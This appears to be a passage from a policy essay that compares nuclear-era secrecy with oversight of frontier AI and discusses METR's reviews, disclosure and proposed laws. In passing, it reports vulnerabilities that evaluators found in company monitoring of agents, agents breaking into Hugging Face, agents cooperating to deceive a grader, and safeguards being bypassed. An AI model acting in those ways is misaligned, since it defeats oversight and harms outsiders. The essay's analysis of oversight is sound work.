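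### What outside evaluators have added

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest parallel in AI to the two versions of the Windscale report. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

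METR read both versions and calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public version's "less than two", which was true but understated how close Anthropic was to a speed-up of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

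The disagreement was small, and METR's own estimate is uncertain. After 11 weeks of work and interviews with about 15 employees, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

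Readers learned of the difference less than three months after Anthropic published its report, while the public waited thirty years for the Penney Report. METR could report it because its agreement let it state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If the private version had been classified, a cleared evaluator might have found the same difference but not been allowed to mention it.

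Evaluators have also found weaknesses in AI companies' monitoring systems. In March a METR employee who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, using the same kind of three-week test.

The companies still set the terms of outside reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions, but they had seen only Anthropic's internal report, not the evidence behind it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February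 to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from agents they use internally. Companies that refuse such studies may have more to hide, and METR cannot make them join.

Companies sometimes disclose problems that no outsider has found. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report, mentions that one of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was impressed that the company had disclosed so much alarming information when it didn't have to. He said his approval assumed that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, which readers of the public version cannot check.

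### Which nuclear failures could recur

AI developers can put outsiders at risk without warning them, as Hanford's managers did. The owners of Hugging Face and of several accounts on other services did not know about OpenAI's test and had not agreed to take part in it. OpenAI did not intend the harm, whereas the Green Run's planners turned off the scrubbers on purpose. But OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test.

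Some delay in warning people can be justified. If Anthropic had announced the gap in its safeguard while it was still open, the announcement would have invited people to exploit it. Software companies have a sensible custom in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details after a fix is ready. This secrecy has an end date, unlike the secrecy of restricted data. OpenAI followed the first part of the custom when it privately told the makers about software flaws its agents had found.

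Classification would make it easier to shut out inspectors. Evaluators now need the company's permission, and a company that refuses has to explain why to customers and the press. Under classification, officials could refuse them on security grounds, which outsiders would find hard to dispute, as the EPA found at Rocky Flats. Even evaluators with clearances might be refused, since the Energy Department has refused information to the Safety Board's cleared staff.

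Classification could also keep lessons from spreading. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, and wants companies to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. The government could share the lessons secretly among cleared companies. That might work for the largest ones, but universities, start-ups and foreign companies also train agents. Publishing a lesson reaches people whom officials would not think to tell, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

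Some AI failures are harder to hide than failures at a plutonium plant, because millions of people use the models and many of them look for faults. In June researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two of Anthropic's models, which led to the government's shutdown order. Nobody outside Hanford could have tested its chimney this way. A law classifying safety findings would not stop customers from discovering flaws in a product on sale, though it might stop the company from confirming them.

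Customers can't expose failures in a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype involved in the July incident, so no customer would have tried it. A government review before release would also have missed it. If a company used its best models mainly to build better ones, customers would expose fewer of its failures, just as those failures became more important.

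Researchers also understand alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, much less well than engineers in 1957 understood reactors. Windscale's designers knew about Wigner energy but had put their instruments in the wrong places. AI developers don't yet know what they need to measure, so their position is closer to that of the people at Hanford who didn't know about iodine in milk, where somebody from another field might have asked the right question. If Kantrowitz's theory that secret organisations correct errors badly is right, it would apply more strongly to AI.

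If frontier models were classified, outside researchers could still learn a lot from open models such as GLM-5.2, which probably share many of the same failures. But hundreds of agents cooperating to deceive a grader may behave differently from a single weaker model, and researchers without access to the strongest systems would have trouble finding out whether they do.

### Remedies and where they could fail

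Several proposals would protect real secrets while still letting outsiders check safety. De Mooy proposes keeping the details of the government's tests classified but publishing the kinds of AI ability that trigger a review and the outcome of each review. Export controls have worked this way for decades. Officials published the length of encryption key that required a licence but kept their assessment methods secret.

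Her plan would set a time limit on reviews, after which the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. Every review would end in one of a fixed set of decisions, such as approval with conditions or a limited release, and the company could appeal. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and the programme could eventually lapse.

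A company can design a model to fall just under a public threshold. De Mooy recognises this problem with limits based on the computing power used in training, because a developer can cheaply add dangerous abilities afterwards. She would use such a limit only to decide which models need a closer look. The automatic release could also go wrong if the government lacked the staff to finish in time. Readers can learn little from a published approval about the quality of the test behind it.

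Her proposals also assume that someone plans to release the model. She points out that current rules examine models one at a time, while some risks come from many agents working together. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description, since investigators found some 1,200 agents exchanging messages.

If frontier AI were classified, evaluators with security clearances could still see the secret parts. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that Congress create an agency to review models for up to 30 days before release. The agency could also check an urgent claim within 72 hours and temporarily restrict a model, but it would have to justify the restriction in writing within 30 days. Several competing outside evaluators would take part. The agency's leaders would serve fixed terms, Congress rather than the companies would fund it,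 and it would have to publish unclassified findings.

The last requirement matters most, because without it the public would have to trust the agency as it once had to trust the AEC. But officials could still write findings that are as uselessly vague as Macmillan's memorandum. Fixed terms do not help if seats stay empty, as has happened at the Safety Board. Funding is another weakness, since CAISI, which Rasser would build on, has about 30 staff and has received only about $30 million since 2024.

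Giving cleared evaluators a legal right to inspect unreleased models might still improve on the present system, in which companies can keep those models from almost everyone. It would reduce the secrecy even if the evaluators could not publish everything. The danger is that Congress would classify the information first and leave the right to inspect for later, as it did with the weapons plants.

Some members of Congress have proposed stronger checks. De Mooy says the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require disclosure, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. Days after OpenAI's announcement in July, six House members from both parties proposed security audits by independent auditors that the Commerce Department would accredit, according to a news story posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Another proposal, the Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities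 halt a model. That power is useful only if officials know that something is wrong, and an audit can find a problem before it does harm.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would help with that by requiring the Commerce Department to report to Congress. The reports would reach people outside the executive branch, whom the Manhattan Project had worked hard to avoid. But the department can pass on only the reports it receives. OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done, and the Savannah River plant's reports went no further than a regional office. If the reports to Congress were classified, members could read them but not discuss them publicly, and few could judge the technical details without outside help.

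Employees may be the only people who know about a problem inside a secret project. California law protects those who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but a state law can't authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets. Employees of a classified AI project would therefore need a safe way to report problems to an inspector general or a congressional committee with cleared staff. American intelligence employees already have such a channel, but in 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump from Congress, even though the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress got the complaint weeks later, after the dispute became public. A complaint about a secret AI project that the president supported could also be withheld, and the public might not learn of the dispute.
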